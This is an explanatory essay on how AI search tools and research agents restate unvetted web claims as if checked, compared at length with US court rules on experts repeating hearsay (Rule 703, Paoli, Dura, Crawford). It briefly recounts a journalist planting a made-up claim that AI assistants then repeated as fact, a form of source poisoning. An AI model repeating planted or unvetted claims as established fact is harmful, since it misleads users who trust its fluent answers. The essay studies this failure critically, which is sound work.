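# How AI summarizers pass along unvetted sources, and what courts learned from experts who did the same

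## How a summary can make an unchecked claim look checked

Source laundering occurs when a trusted intermediary restates a claim without vetting it, making the claim seem more reliable. Vetting means checking whether a source is competent, honest and right, which is different from checking whether a quotation is accurate. AI search tools raise this problem because they read web pages for a user and return one fluent answer. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because expert witnesses often base their opinions on what people who aren't in court wrote or told them.

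In a hypothetical case, a driver sues over a collision that he claims damaged a disc in his spine. The other side calls a physician, who has found an unsigned report in the case file that says "damage of this kind takes years to develop". She repeats this to the jury. She does not know who wrote the report, has not tried to find out, and has no view of her own on how fast such damage develops. The jurors believe her because she is a doctor with twenty years of practice.

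The driver goes home and asks an AI search tool whether a collision can cause this kind of damage. The tool retrieves an anonymous web page containing the same sentence and writes a calm paragraph with a link at the end, repeating the page's wording that damage of this kind takes years to develop. The tool has served him well all year for recipes and tax forms, so he believes the claim too and starts to think about dropping the suit.

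Both times, the listeners trusted the sentence as much as they trusted the speaker. It may be true, but nobody had checked the person who first wrote it.

*When Experts Rely on Experts* (Temple Law, 2015) describes *James v. Ruiz*, a New Jersey case in which a doctor testified that he or she had looked at a CT scan and seen a bulging disc. A lawyer then asked whether that finding was consistent with the report of a radiologist who was not in court, and the doctor said it was. That answer gave the jury a second medical opinion from someone nobody could question. The appeals court did not allow this, because asking whether two opinions are "consistent" is an indirect way of telling the jury what the absent expert concluded. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from the web, in which a journalist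 planted a made-up claim on a personal page and found mainstream AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day.

### What courts hold against an absent speaker

In an American jury trial, the jurors decide what happened and the judge decides which evidence they may hear, a role lawyers call gatekeeping. An ordinary witness reports what she saw or heard herself, while an expert witness has training the jurors lack and may give them an opinion. Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, lets experts base that opinion even on material that wasn't admitted as evidence, if experts in the field reasonably rely on such material.

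The unsigned report is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) prints the federal definition with the drafting committee's notes, which explain why courts distrust such statements. A witness can misperceive an event, misremember it or describe it inaccurately. To guard against these errors, the Anglo-American tradition requires witnesses to swear an oath, testify in front of the people who will decide the facts, and submit to cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing side. The committee put most weight on cross-examination, though it called faith in the method a "belief, or perhaps hope".

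Whoever wrote the unsigned report met none of these conditions. The writer may have looked at the wrong scan, worked for an insurer, or not been a doctor. The physician on the stand, however honest, cannot answer questions on the writer's behalf.

Even so, the committee thought that evidence given without the three conditions is often better than evidence given with them, and that throwing all of it out would be "clear folly". So the law generally excludes hearsay but admits many kinds of it where the circumstances suggest that it is reliable. The committee acknowledged that critics found this scheme bulky and bad at separating good hearsay from bad. The rule is therefore a crude filter for truth, though it tracks fairly well whether anybody has had a chance to test the speaker.

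Whether a statement counts as hearsay also depends on what a party uses it to prove. In the committee's example, a car manufacturer may show a jury complaint letters from a dealer's customers to explain why it ended the dealer's franchise, because for that purpose it matters only that customers complained. The same letters would be hearsay if the manufacturer used them to prove that the dealer had cheated those customers. Similarly, the anonymous web page is strong evidence that someone published a sentence about spinal discs, but very weak evidence that the sentence is true.

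### From a list of links to a single answer

A search index is a stored catalogue of web pages that a search engine checks for matches to a query. For most of the web's history, the user then got a ranked list of links and had to open some of them. A language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, can summarize the pages it is given. An answer engine is a search product that uses a language model to return a written answer with links, either above the ranked list or in place of it. It usually does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model writes its answer from documents that a search has found.

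A research agent goes further by planning and running many searches, reading the results and writing a report with citations. According to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), such agents now combine material from hundreds of web sources in one report, more than most readers would open.

The old list of links made people look at several websites, though the sites weren't always reliable and people were never especially good at judging them. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that this small effort led users to compare claims, and that a single composed answer removes the occasion to do so. She adds that fluent text gains credibility from appearing inside tools that people already trust for everyday work, such as a search engine or an email program. Her article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment of its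 own, but it describes the driver's evening rather well.

### Fabrication, misquotation and laundering

AI answers can mislead readers about sources in several ways, and public discussion tends to call all of them "hallucination". Two familiar failures need to be distinguished from laundering, because the checks that expose them don't detect laundering.

| Failure | In the driver's case | What would expose it |
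|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The answer cites a medical article that does not exist | Looking the article up |
| Misquotation | The page has "can take years" and the answer has "takes years" | Reading the page |
| Laundering | Page and answer match word for word, and the page's author was guessing | Asking who wrote the page and how they knew |

Fabrication has had most of the attention. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such incidents, which held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged fewer new cases each quarter in 2026, with 462 in the first, 435 in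 the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better AI models and tools. Fabrication is the easiest of the three to catch by machine. The nonprofit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find.

Checking that a source exists doesn't catch misquotation. Onweller and colleagues had fourteen language models write cited reports, fetched the cited pages and used another model, calibrated through human review, to grade each claim against its page. For the eleven leading commercial models, the links worked at least 94% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left the matter uncertain, so the failures range from plain error to overreach. Hicks likewise argues that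 someone has to read a real case cited in a legal brief to know whether it supports the argument, because a lookup can't show this.

Even if an agent passed every one of these tests, with working links and every sentence matching its page, the pages could still be wrong, and the score would not show it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small research agent, found that when the agent could see 1,500 characters of each source, 58% of its cited claims were supported by the cited source. This figure was the same whether the sources came from the agent's own search or from the reference set of correct ones, so it did not indicate whether the agent had found the right sources.

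Jutta Haider, who studies information literacy in Sweden, describes a clear case of laundering in *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* (Haider, 2024). In 2024 she asked Microsoft's Copilot about a film promoting climate change denial. Copilot presented it as a documentary that offered a different perspective and featured "prominent scientists". It invented nothing and linked every statement to a real source, but many of its descriptions of such films and books closely followed their own promotional material. Haider also asked about a German climate denial organisation under its English and German names. The English name produced something close to the organisation's description of itself, while the German name produced an account of a lobby group spreading misinformation, probably because Wikipedia had an article on the group in German but not in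 English. These were spot checks rather than a systematic comparison, and the products have changed a good deal since. They still show that how critical an answer is can depend on which pages exist.

Commentators regularly misclassify such cases. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the written answer above Google's search results, repeated a published April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, treats this as an AI hallucination. But the system didn't invent the story. It failed to identify a, published story as a joke, and work on preventing invented citations would not fix that. Statistics can also blur the distinction between invented and repeated errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported major accuracy issues in 20% of AI assistants' news answers,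 a category that included both invented details and outdated information.

Some researchers have begun to assess the credibility of sources separately from whether an answer agrees with them. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) do this for the pages that chat assistants cite. Einarsson and colleagues asked five experts to review answers written for an Icelandic public information service on the European Union. Of 187 answers that drew on open web search, 65 (35%) cited at least one source that the experts flagged. Some of those flags were for irrelevance, so 35% overstates how often answers passed along untrustworthy sources, but distrust was the most common complaint about web sources. Among the web answers, how well an answer read gave no indication of whether its sources were sound.

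Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a more abstract version of the argument in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They define semantic laundering as what happens when a weakly supported claim passes through an interface the system trusts and is then treated as well supported, although no step added a new observation or a validated rule of inference. Their main example is an agent that consults a second language model presented as an "expert" tool and treats the reply as an observation of the world. They argue that a better model would not help, because the mistake lies in how the system labels what it receives. This result is theoretical and holds only for systems that treat every tool's output alike. Their remedy is to count the output of sensors and database queries as observations and a language model's output only as a proposal. Web search fits this scheme awkwardly because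 a retrieved page, like the letters to the car manufacturer, is an observation only that someone made a claim. An agent launders the claim when it stores the page as an observation of the fact claimed.

A summary can make an unchecked claim look checked without anyone intending to deceive. The older phrase "information laundering" usually describes propagandists who plant a story in an obscure outlet and wait for a respectable one to pick it up. Propagandists can exploit an answer engine the same way by planting pages, but the engine would just as easily make an amateur's honest mistake look checked.

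### Three questions to ask of an intermediary

People constantly rely on intermediaries and could not manage without them, so restating someone else's claim is not in itself a fault. Whether it becomes laundering depends on the answers to three questions, which apply to both doctors and search tools.

A witness or system that repeats a source's claim without adding its own judgement is a conduit. The invented physician was a conduit. The doctor in *James v. Ruiz* was not a conduit for the scan, because the doctor had read it; only the radiologist's opinion came through unexamined. It is harder to tell whether an answer engine is a conduit. It selects pages and condenses them, which resembles judgement, but it may have selected them because they matched the query, without assessing whether their authors knew the subject.

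Whether a source is fit to rely on depends on the claim and on the habits of the field. Temple Law's *Making Sense of F.R.E. 703 (Experts and Inadmissible Evidence)* gives the example of a psychologist who interviews a person's teachers and relatives before diagnosing a learning disability. Psychologists normally work that way, and a diagnosis based partly on such interviews is respectable. Few physicians would base an opinion on a report without knowing who wrote it. On the open web there is often no settled professional habit for judging sources, and Einarsson and colleagues note that people dispute whether an AI provider should decide which sources deserve trust.

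A listener who learns that a claim comes from an unsigned report can discount it. That requires provenance, a record of where the claim came from, who passed it along and what anyone checked on the way. When an expert repeats hearsay to explain an opinion, the judge can warn the jury about the absent speakers. The sample warning in *Making Sense of F.R.E. 703* reads, "They are not here to be asked questions." A link under an AI answer gives the source's address but usually leaves out the rest of the record. Haider observed that links also make the text look more authoritative, and that effect reaches even people who never open one. Most people may not open them, as Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

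The comparison between search answers and court testimony has limits. One important difference is that in court, other people have the job of questioning an expert's sources. The driver's lawyer can make the physician admit that she doesn't know who wrote the report, and the judge can keep its contents from the jury. When the driver reads a search answer at home, there is usually nobody else to challenge or screen it, so he would have to open the link, notice that the page has no author, and decide for himself how much that matters.

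## Rule 703 and experts who repeated other people's claims, 1975 to 2010

Before 1975, the physician in the driver's case would have struggled to use the unsigned report at all. Under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, an expert generally had to base an opinion on what she had observed herself or on facts already in evidence. Epps (1994), in *Clarifying the Meaning of Federal Rule of Evidence 703*, describes two ways lawyers met this requirement. An expert with enough time could sit in court and listen to the other witnesses. More often, a lawyer asked a hypothetical question, reciting the facts those witnesses had sworn to and asking what the expert would conclude if they were all true.

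Judges made exceptions for two kinds of expert. They let doctors use certain kinds of hearsay, and in 1928 a Wisconsin court accepted medical testimony that drew on other doctors' reports. They also let appraisers cite the prices of comparable land when the government had to pay for property it was taking. Otherwise they were strict, and in 1966 a federal appeals court refused an expert appraisal that relied on the appraisals of people who weren't experts.

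The old rule kept every step of the expert's reasoning in the courtroom, where the other side could test it, but it also made trials slow and rather artificial. The drafters of the federal rules, whose notes appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), observed that critics of expert testimony complained mostly about the hypothetical question.

### The physician and the "accidentologist"

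Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in January 1975. Rule 703 dropped the common-law restriction and let experts use material from outside the courtroom, admissible or not, if it was of a type that experts in the field reasonably rely on. By 1994, according to Epps, twenty-four states had copied the rule word for word.

In notes printed with the *Rules of Evidence*, the drafting committee said it wanted courts to accept the way experts work outside court, and gave the example of a physician. A physician bases a diagnosis on statements from patients and relatives, reports and opinions from nurses, technicians and other doctors, as well as hospital records and X-rays. A party could get most of this into evidence, but only by calling many witnesses to authenticate it. Since the physician "makes life-and-death decisions in reliance upon" these sources, the committee thought that his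 own validation of them, subject to cross-examination, should be enough for a court.

The argument depends on the expert actually doing that validation. If a nurse's note records a high fever but the patient seems cool, a competent physician will take the temperature again. Physicians also learn over the years which laboratories make mistakes. Perrin, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, quotes a court that trusted experts because experience teaches them to "separate the wheat from the chaff".

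Schachtman Law's *Rule of Evidence 703*, a critical essay by a practising lawyer, argues that the medical example is misleading. Doctors sometimes act on incomplete information because they have no time to get more, whereas a court is supposed to deliberate. Opinions in a hospital chart would usually be admissible anyway, under the hearsay exception for business records, so the example gives little support to experts who rely on opinions from elsewhere.

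The committee foresaw that parties might use the new rule to get around the old exclusions, and it gave an example of an opinion that would still be inadmissible. An "accidentologist" could not give the jury his opinion of where two cars collided if he based it on what bystanders told him. The committee wrote that his reliance on their statements fails the test, but it did not explain why. Schachtman Law objects that bystanders' statements can be essential for reconstructing an accident. Epps also imagines an investigator whose field customarily uses eyewitness estimates of speed, and thinks the jury should know about that reliance.

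A plausible explanation is that training in skid marks and crushed metal doesn't help an accidentologist tell a reliable bystander from an unreliable one. Jurors could listen to the bystanders themselves and judge them just as well, so the accidentologist would add only his title to their story.

### Who decides what reliance is reasonable

Temple Law calls Rule 703 partly a "trust the expert" rule, but the 1975 text left open how far that trust should go. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave opposite answers eleven years apart.

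The earlier case, *In re Japanese Electronic Products* (1983), began when American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring over prices. They offered reports by economists, but the trial judge excluded much of this material based on his own list of considerations, such as how far an opinion depended on untrustworthy sources and whether the expert had acknowledged their weaknesses. The Third Circuit ruled that this was a legal error, because the economists had sworn that people in their field rely on such data and nobody had contradicted them. The judge should have determined what economists consider reliable, regardless of his own view of the data, and left the rest to cross-examination.

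This approach has considerable merit, because a judge has no particular skill at choosing between price series. But it also let experts vouch for their own practices, and in 1990 the Third Circuit went further and held that one expert's sworn word would generally be enough. The U.S. Department of Justice had already raised the problem in a brief that the Supreme Court invited in the television case. The brief's questions presented included whether a judge may exclude testimony he finds untrustworthy when other experts rely on the same type of data. The Supreme Court decided the case in 1986 without answering that question.

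Other judges were less deferential. In 1985 Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, heard claims that the herbicide Agent Orange had made people ill. A doctor based his opinion on forms on which the plaintiffs had checked off their own symptoms, which ranged from baldness to serious cancers. Patients usually have a reason to be candid with a doctor because they hope for a cure, Weinstein noted, but these plaintiffs had a reason to list everything. He held that a judge must exclude an opinion based entirely on data so weak that no reasonable expert could use them.

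In *In re Paoli RR Yard PCB Litigation* (1994), the Third Circuit replaced its own view with Weinstein's. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, that trial judges must act as gatekeepers for expert testimony, and the Third Circuit concluded that its old approach had left that job to the experts. From then on, the trial judge had to evaluate independently whether data of that type gave "good grounds" for the expert's conclusion. Experts' customary practice remained one factor among several.

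The plaintiffs in *Paoli* blamed their illnesses on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. One of their doctors had tested their blood and fat for PCBs but had neither examined them nor read their medical records, and he relied on a symptom checklist they had filled in. The Third Circuit upheld the exclusion of his opinion. Another doctor had physically examined only two of the thirteen people she gave opinions about. The court did not treat that alone as grounds for exclusion, because other physicians' records can reliably show that a person is ill. It held that a doctor preparing for litigation generally must either examine the patient or review the medical records, and that the patient's own account, given for the lawsuit, isn't enough.

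Both doctors relied on out-of-court statements, so hearsay did not distinguish them. Records deserve more trust, according to an old treatise the court quoted, because the nurse or physician who writes one has seen the patient and has an interest in describing the case accurately. Weighing such reasons is a form of vetting. The court also stressed that the standard is lower than correctness, so a judge may think an expert is wrong and still find that she had good grounds.

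An outline by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, groups the cases in which judges found an expert's reliance unreasonable into four categories. In these cases, the expert ignored necessary data, considered data they should have excluded, relied on incorrect data, or based the opinion on a foundation that experts would not generally find reliable.

Rule 703's test still has a large gap because it applies to types of material rather than individual items. Physicians reasonably rely on radiology reports, but a particular report may come from a tired radiologist who read the wrong scan. In 2000 the advisory committee called reasonable reliance "a relatively narrow inquiry" and left the question of whether an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion to Rule 702. That is the general rule on expert reliability, which courts now also apply to experts who use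 AI tools.

Schachtman Law gives an example of testimony that the two rules can fail to exclude. After a judge approves an expert's opinion, the expert also cites an unfinished, unpublished study that she knows only through a faulty translation. Her opinion doesn't need the study, so a court might call the addition harmless. But it makes her opinion seem to the jury to have extra support.

### Experts as mouthpieces

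Even when an expert relies on a reasonable kind of source, she may not simply act as a conduit for its conclusions. This rule is hard to apply because nearly everything an expert knows came from somebody else. Epps quotes a 1989 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, that distinguishes an expert's own knowledge from hearsay. What a witness learned from others can become her own knowledge, but it remains hearsay if she offers it on the absent person's authority and does not vouch for its truth herself.

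The same court applied this prohibition in *In re James Wilson Associates* (1992), a dispute about a building's state of repair. A consulting engineer had assessed the building, but an architect testified. The court held that the architect could use the engineer's findings to form an architectural opinion, but could not act as the engineer's "spokesman" by vouching for the truth of those findings.

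Posner (2002) worked out the principle in more detail, again for the Seventh Circuit, in *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana, Inc. v. CTS Corporation*. Solvents had contaminated a well field that supplied water to Elkhart, Indiana. Dura faced a claim for the cost of the clean-up and wanted CTS to pay a share, so it had to prove that CTS's plant had stood inside the field's "capture zone", the area from which groundwater flows to the wells. Dura's only expert, the hydrogeologist Nicholas Valkenburg, put the plant inside the zone, but he admitted that he was no expert in mathematical models of groundwater and that colleagues at his firm had done the modelling.

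Posner accepted that experts use assistants, who normally needn't testify. The opposing side can question them before trial and can ask the expert whether he supervised them properly. Posner also accepted that a physician may rely on an X-ray without being a radiologist. In *Dura*, however, the modellers had made choices that Valkenburg could not assess or defend. They had adapted their programs to estimate conditions some twenty years in the past, and they had calibrated one model by eye. One called model-building an "iterative process", which Posner took to mean tinkering until the results look satisfactory. Since Dura was paying the firm, he expected the modellers to use any room for judgement in Dura's favour. He wrote that a scientist may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty".

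Judge Diane Wood dissented, arguing that Valkenburg had made the most important decisions. He had told the modellers to assume that the wells pumped six million gallons a day, rather than the five million assumed in the government's study, and to change two other inputs. CTS had spent much of a four-day examination attacking those adjustments, which Valkenburg could explain himself, but the majority disqualified him over the choice of software. Her objection shows how much a ruling can depend on which issue the court treats as the main dispute, because the same witness can be an expert on one step of an argument and merely repeat someone else's claims on the next.

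An expert can also do a lot of work and still just repeat other people's claims on the most important point. In *Loeffel Steel Products, Inc. v. Delta Brands, Inc.* (Cole, 2005), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois considered a damages expert called by the suppliers of a defective steel-processing line. The expert put the buyer's loss at about $248,000. His core assumption, that two extra workers and more shifts could make up for the defects, came from the suppliers' own employees. They also told him that workers could correct one remaining fault by hand in a minute or less per coil of steel. He raised this to five minutes to be "conservative" and multiplied it over ten years of shifts.

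The rounding made the estimate look careful but did not test whether the manual correction worked. Cole excluded the testimony, partly for other faults such as a poor choice of comparison companies. Later courts have often quoted the decision for the point that Rule 703 does not let an expert become the mouthpiece of the people whose statements he relies on.

The same problem arises even with published research. Schachtman Law criticizes experts who cite a study to pass along the researchers' conclusions, when an expert ought to be able to read the methods and results and draw her own. It cites a 2004 guide in the *British Medical Journal* that advises readers to skip the discussion section, where researchers interpret their findings. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court counted it against the plaintiffs' experts that the researchers behind certain studies had declined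 to infer that PCBs cause cancer. Schachtman Law agrees with the result but argues that the Court should have looked at the data instead of treating the researchers' opinions as an authority.

Lawyers have also tried to introduce an absent expert's opinion without having a witness repeat it. In *James v. Ruiz*, the case about the bulging disc, the lawyer tried this by asking whether two doctors' findings were "consistent". According to Temple Law, the court held that the bar on conduits covers such questions.

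### The argument over what the jury should hear

Rule 703, as Congress enacted it, settled what an expert could rely on but left unclear whether she could tell the jury about it, and federal judges disagreed for twenty-five years. In 1988 the Seventh Circuit allowed an FBI agent interpreting code words to repeat an informant's statements as part of the basis for his opinion. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit called it an error to admit this kind of hearsay without an instruction limiting its use. In 2000, months before an amendment addressed the question, the Eighth Circuit upheld a trial court's decision to admit hearsay through a vocational rehabilitation counsellor, in the case of a woman who had received an electric shock from a coffee maker at work. Epps found courts that went further than the Seventh Circuit. One let an expert in aviation medicine describe what a dead pilot's friends had said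 about him, to support an opinion that the pilot was under great stress. Another upheld a finding that a company was insolvent, based on an expert's account of a financial report that was never in evidence.

Law professor Ronald Carlson argued from the mid-1980s for limits on how jurors may use the hearsay behind an expert's opinion. His *Experts, Judges, and Commentators* still listed as a central open question whether a party could formally introduce those hearsay reports. The strongest reason for saying no is that the expert would then control what counts as evidence. In one of Epps's examples, a court throws out an arson suspect's confession, but a fire marshal who has read it could rely on it and repeat it to the jury. In another, a court excludes a driver's statement about his speed because the police obtained it illegally, but an accident expert could repeat it in court. Parties would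 soon learn to "feed" their experts whatever they could not prove in the ordinary way.

Paul Rice replied to Carlson in 1987 and argued for unrestricted use of any information on which an expert reasonably relies. The best argument for this position is that it makes little sense to let jurors believe an expert's conclusion but forbid them to believe the information behind it. If a doctor concludes that a patient had an infection because a laboratory reported bacteria in the blood, a juror who accepts the conclusion for that reason has accepted the report as true. When the expert relies on such a report and the judge has confirmed that experts reasonably do so, the report has passed a test of trustworthiness, much as hearsay does under the recognised exceptions. Hiding the basis would also leave the jury less able to judge the opinion, a point Epps takes seriously.

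Rice's logic is hard to fault, but it assumes that the test of reasonable reliance screens out unreliable sources. When the Third Circuit generally treated one expert's sworn word as sufficient, his rule would have let parties prove almost anything that an expert was willing to call customary. His position looks better after *Paoli*, but a judge who approves a type of source still has not examined the particular person who made the statement, and the other side still can't cross-examine that person.

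Edward Imwinkelried, whose work Carlson was answering in *Experts, Judges, and Commentators*, paid more attention to what the rule covers. In a later article in the *William & Mary Law Review*, he contends that "facts or data" means only information about the particular case. General research that supports an expert's method falls outside the phrase, and a judge has to test it as scientific knowledge under Rule 702. A note that the driver's scan showed a bulging disc is information about the case, while the statement that such damage takes years to develop is a general claim about medicine. On Imwinkelried's reading, the physician's side would need to show that the general claim itself has scientific support, not just that doctors commonly read unsigned reports.

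Schachtman Law argues that Rule 703 should not let an expert rely on another expert's opinion at all, because the rule mentions facts and data but not opinions. The drafters rejected this reading in their 2000 note to Rule 702, where they explained that "data" includes the reliable opinions of other experts. Physicians were already using the opinions of nurses and colleagues in 1975.

### The balancing test of 2000

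On the question that divided Carlson and Rice, the committee mostly sided with Carlson. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2000 added a third sentence to Rule 703. It lets the party who called the expert disclose otherwise inadmissible facts or data to the jury only if their value in helping the jurors evaluate the opinion "substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect". Prejudice here means the risk that jurors will treat the material as proof that its contents are true.

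The word "substantially" makes this a demanding test. Under Rule 403, the general rule for evidence that might mislead a jury, a judge may exclude evidence only if the danger substantially outweighs the evidence's value, so the judge admits it when the two are about equal. The 2000 amendment reverses this default, so the jury does not hear the material if its value is about equal to the danger or only a little greater.

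Even if the physician's side had persuaded the judge that doctors reasonably rely on unsigned reports, the judge would then have to consider how much it would help the jurors to hear that damage of this kind "takes years to develop". It would help very little, because the physician has no reasoning of her own for them to evaluate. The danger is large, because the sentence answers the question the jurors have to decide. A surgeon who explains how a blood test led her to rule out an infection has a stronger case for mentioning the result, since nobody could follow her reasoning without it.

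Under the amendment, experts may still rely on inadmissible material, and their opinions remain admissible. The opposing party may show the jury as much of the basis for an opinion as it likes. If it attacks that basis, the expert's side can often answer with material it couldn't have used at the start. A party that expects such an attack may also ask to present the awkward facts first, to "remove the sting", and the judge should take this into account.

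The amendment bound only the federal courts, and some states chose their own rules. Minnesota's is stricter. Under *Rule 703. Bases of Opinion Testimony by Experts*, published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, the proponent generally can't present the underlying data unless they are admissible on their own. In civil cases, judges can make an exception for good cause if the data are particularly trustworthy. Pennsylvania took the opposite approach and required experts to testify to the facts on which their opinions rest, according to the rule quoted by Schachtman Law.

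Temple Law's advice to experts illustrates how little they may say about colleagues' opinions. An expert may write that she reached a conclusion and then consulted three others in her field, but not that they all agreed with her. This keeps the colleagues' words from the jury, though jurors who hear that she consulted them and kept her opinion will probably guess what they said. Temple Law itself recommends presenting the consultation as a sign of thoroughness.

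### An instruction that is hard to follow

When basis material reaches the jury under the balancing test, the judge must give a limiting instruction if a party asks for one. The instruction tells jurors that they may use the material to evaluate the expert's opinion but not as proof that its contents are true. Judges have long doubted that people can do this. According to Schachtman Law, Judge Learned Hand called such instructions a "mental gymnastic" in 1932, and Judge Jerome Frank wrote of "judicial deception" in 1956.

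Expert testimony adds a logical difficulty to the psychological one. The complaint letters that a car manufacturer received about a dealer could explain its decision to drop him even if every letter was false, but a laboratory report supports a doctor's diagnosis only if the report is true. Jurors who strictly obey the instruction, and who have no other evidence of the laboratory's finding, must therefore reject the opinion as unsupported. If they accept it because the expert found the report good enough, Schachtman Law argues, the expert has decided a fact that was for the jury to decide.

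The instruction does make sense for one purpose, since jurors can use the basis to lower their opinion of the expert without assuming that any of it is true. If they learn that the physician took her central claim from a report by an unknown author, they can discount her testimony whether or not the report is right. This may be the best defence of the amendment's lopsided design. The opponent usually wants the basis disclosed to raise doubt, which is a proper use, while the proponent usually hopes that jurors will find it convincing.

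The committee seems to have shared some of the doubts. Its note tells judges to consider, before allowing disclosure, whether a limiting instruction would work in the circumstances. An instruction also creates a tactical problem because it draws attention to the material it is meant to contain. Schachtman Law describes lawyers who were delighted when their opponents were foolish enough to ask for one.

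### What the other side gets to see

Rule 705 lets an expert state her opinion and her reasons without first going through the underlying facts or data, unless the judge orders otherwise. She must disclose the facts or data if asked on cross-examination. This spares the jury the old hypothetical question and suits the party that called her. Schachtman Law complains that the expert spends most of her time on her qualifications and then announces a conclusion, leaving the cross-examiner to dig out the basis while the judge and jury look at the clock.

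A lawyer needs information to prepare for that digging, and Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the other side's expert to disclose it. An expert hired to testify must sign a written report and give it to the opposing party, by default at least ninety days before trial. The report must contain all her opinions and the reasons for them, her qualifications, her pay, and the "facts or data" she considered. "Considered" is broader than "relied on", so it includes a study that she read and then set aside, which may be the one the opponent most wants to see. A 2010 amendment narrowed the duty somewhat by protecting draft reports and most correspondence between the expert and the lawyers.

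Courts enforce this duty to disclose experts, and Dura lost its case over it. When CTS challenged Valkenburg, Dura produced sworn statements from the four people who had worked on the models and could have defended them. The deadline for expert reports had passed six months earlier, and the suit was in its seventh year. The trial judge struck the statements, and Posner upheld the ruling, remarking that Dura's silence about the other experts might have been strategic. In 2000, the drafters also amended the rule on ordinary witnesses so that a party can't avoid the disclosure requirements by presenting an expert as a layperson.

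In American civil cases, the opponent receives nearly everything about an expert's sources well before the trial, while the jury hears the opinion but not the inadmissible part of its basis, unless the opponent brings it up or the judge finds that it passes Rule 703's balancing test. The rules differ because the opponent can investigate the sources and the jury can't. An opponent who learns that a claim comes from an unsigned report can look for its author, question the expert under oath and hire another expert to reply. Jurors have to decide on what they hear in the courtroom, and another confident statement from someone they can't question may only make the opinion sound better supported than it is.

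The arrangement depends on an opponent with the money and skill to use the information it receives. Schachtman Law warns that tracking down the people behind an expert's opinion can be expensive, and advises lawyers always to ask whom the expert consulted. If nobody asks, the jury may never learn how weak the opinion's basis was. In criminal trials, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses adds another limit, which the Supreme Court applied to absent analysts in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024).

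England puts more of the burden on the expert. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, her duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying her. In her report, she must give details of the literature and other material she relied on, and make clear which of the stated facts are within her own knowledge. She must also identify whoever carried out any test or measurement she used and say whether she supervised it. Where experts' opinions differ, she must summarise the range and give reasons for her own view. English judges decide nearly all civil cases without a jury, so the judge normally reads the same account of the sources as the opposing party.

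## Experts and absent witnesses in criminal trials, 2004 to 2024

The rules of evidence let a judge decide that an absent person's report is good enough for an expert to use. The judge has less freedom in a criminal trial, because the Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The clause limits how prosecutors can use statements from people who don't come to court. It wouldn't help the driver, whose case is a civil suit, and courts haven't extended it to hearsay that an accused person offers in his own defence.

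### What *Crawford* changed

From 1980 to 2004, a judge could admit an absent witness's statement against the accused if it seemed reliable enough, either because it fell under a long-established exception to the hearsay rule or because there were particular reasons to trust it. The Supreme Court dropped this approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). As the Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) describes *Crawford*, the Constitution demands a particular way of finding out whether evidence is reliable, "by testing in the crucible of cross-examination", rather than reliable evidence as such. Wendlandt (2025) quotes the Supreme Court on this point in *Commonwealth vs. Elana Gordon*, a Massachusetts decision on the right to confront witnesses. The Court compared skipping cross-examination because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping the jury because the defendant is obviously guilty.

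*Crawford* covers only "testimonial" statements. Prosecutors can use such a statement as proof of what it says only if the speaker is unavailable and the accused has already had a chance to cross-examine her. The Court did not fully define the term, though it put police interrogations at its core. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), it adopted a working test under which answers to police questions are testimonial if the questioning is mainly meant to establish past events that may matter in a later prosecution. Statements that help police deal with an ongoing emergency usually are not testimonial. In *United States v. Cazares*, Piersol (2015) held for a federal appeals court in California that a conversation between two gang members about the history of a gun was not testimonial either. Justice Clarence Thomas has long preferred a narrower definition, limited mostly to formal documents such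 as affidavits, depositions and confessions.

*Crawford* rests on a disputed reading of eighteenth-century history. Sharp (2026) notes in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* that Justice Samuel Alito pointed in 2025 to newer scholarship that casts doubt on that reading.

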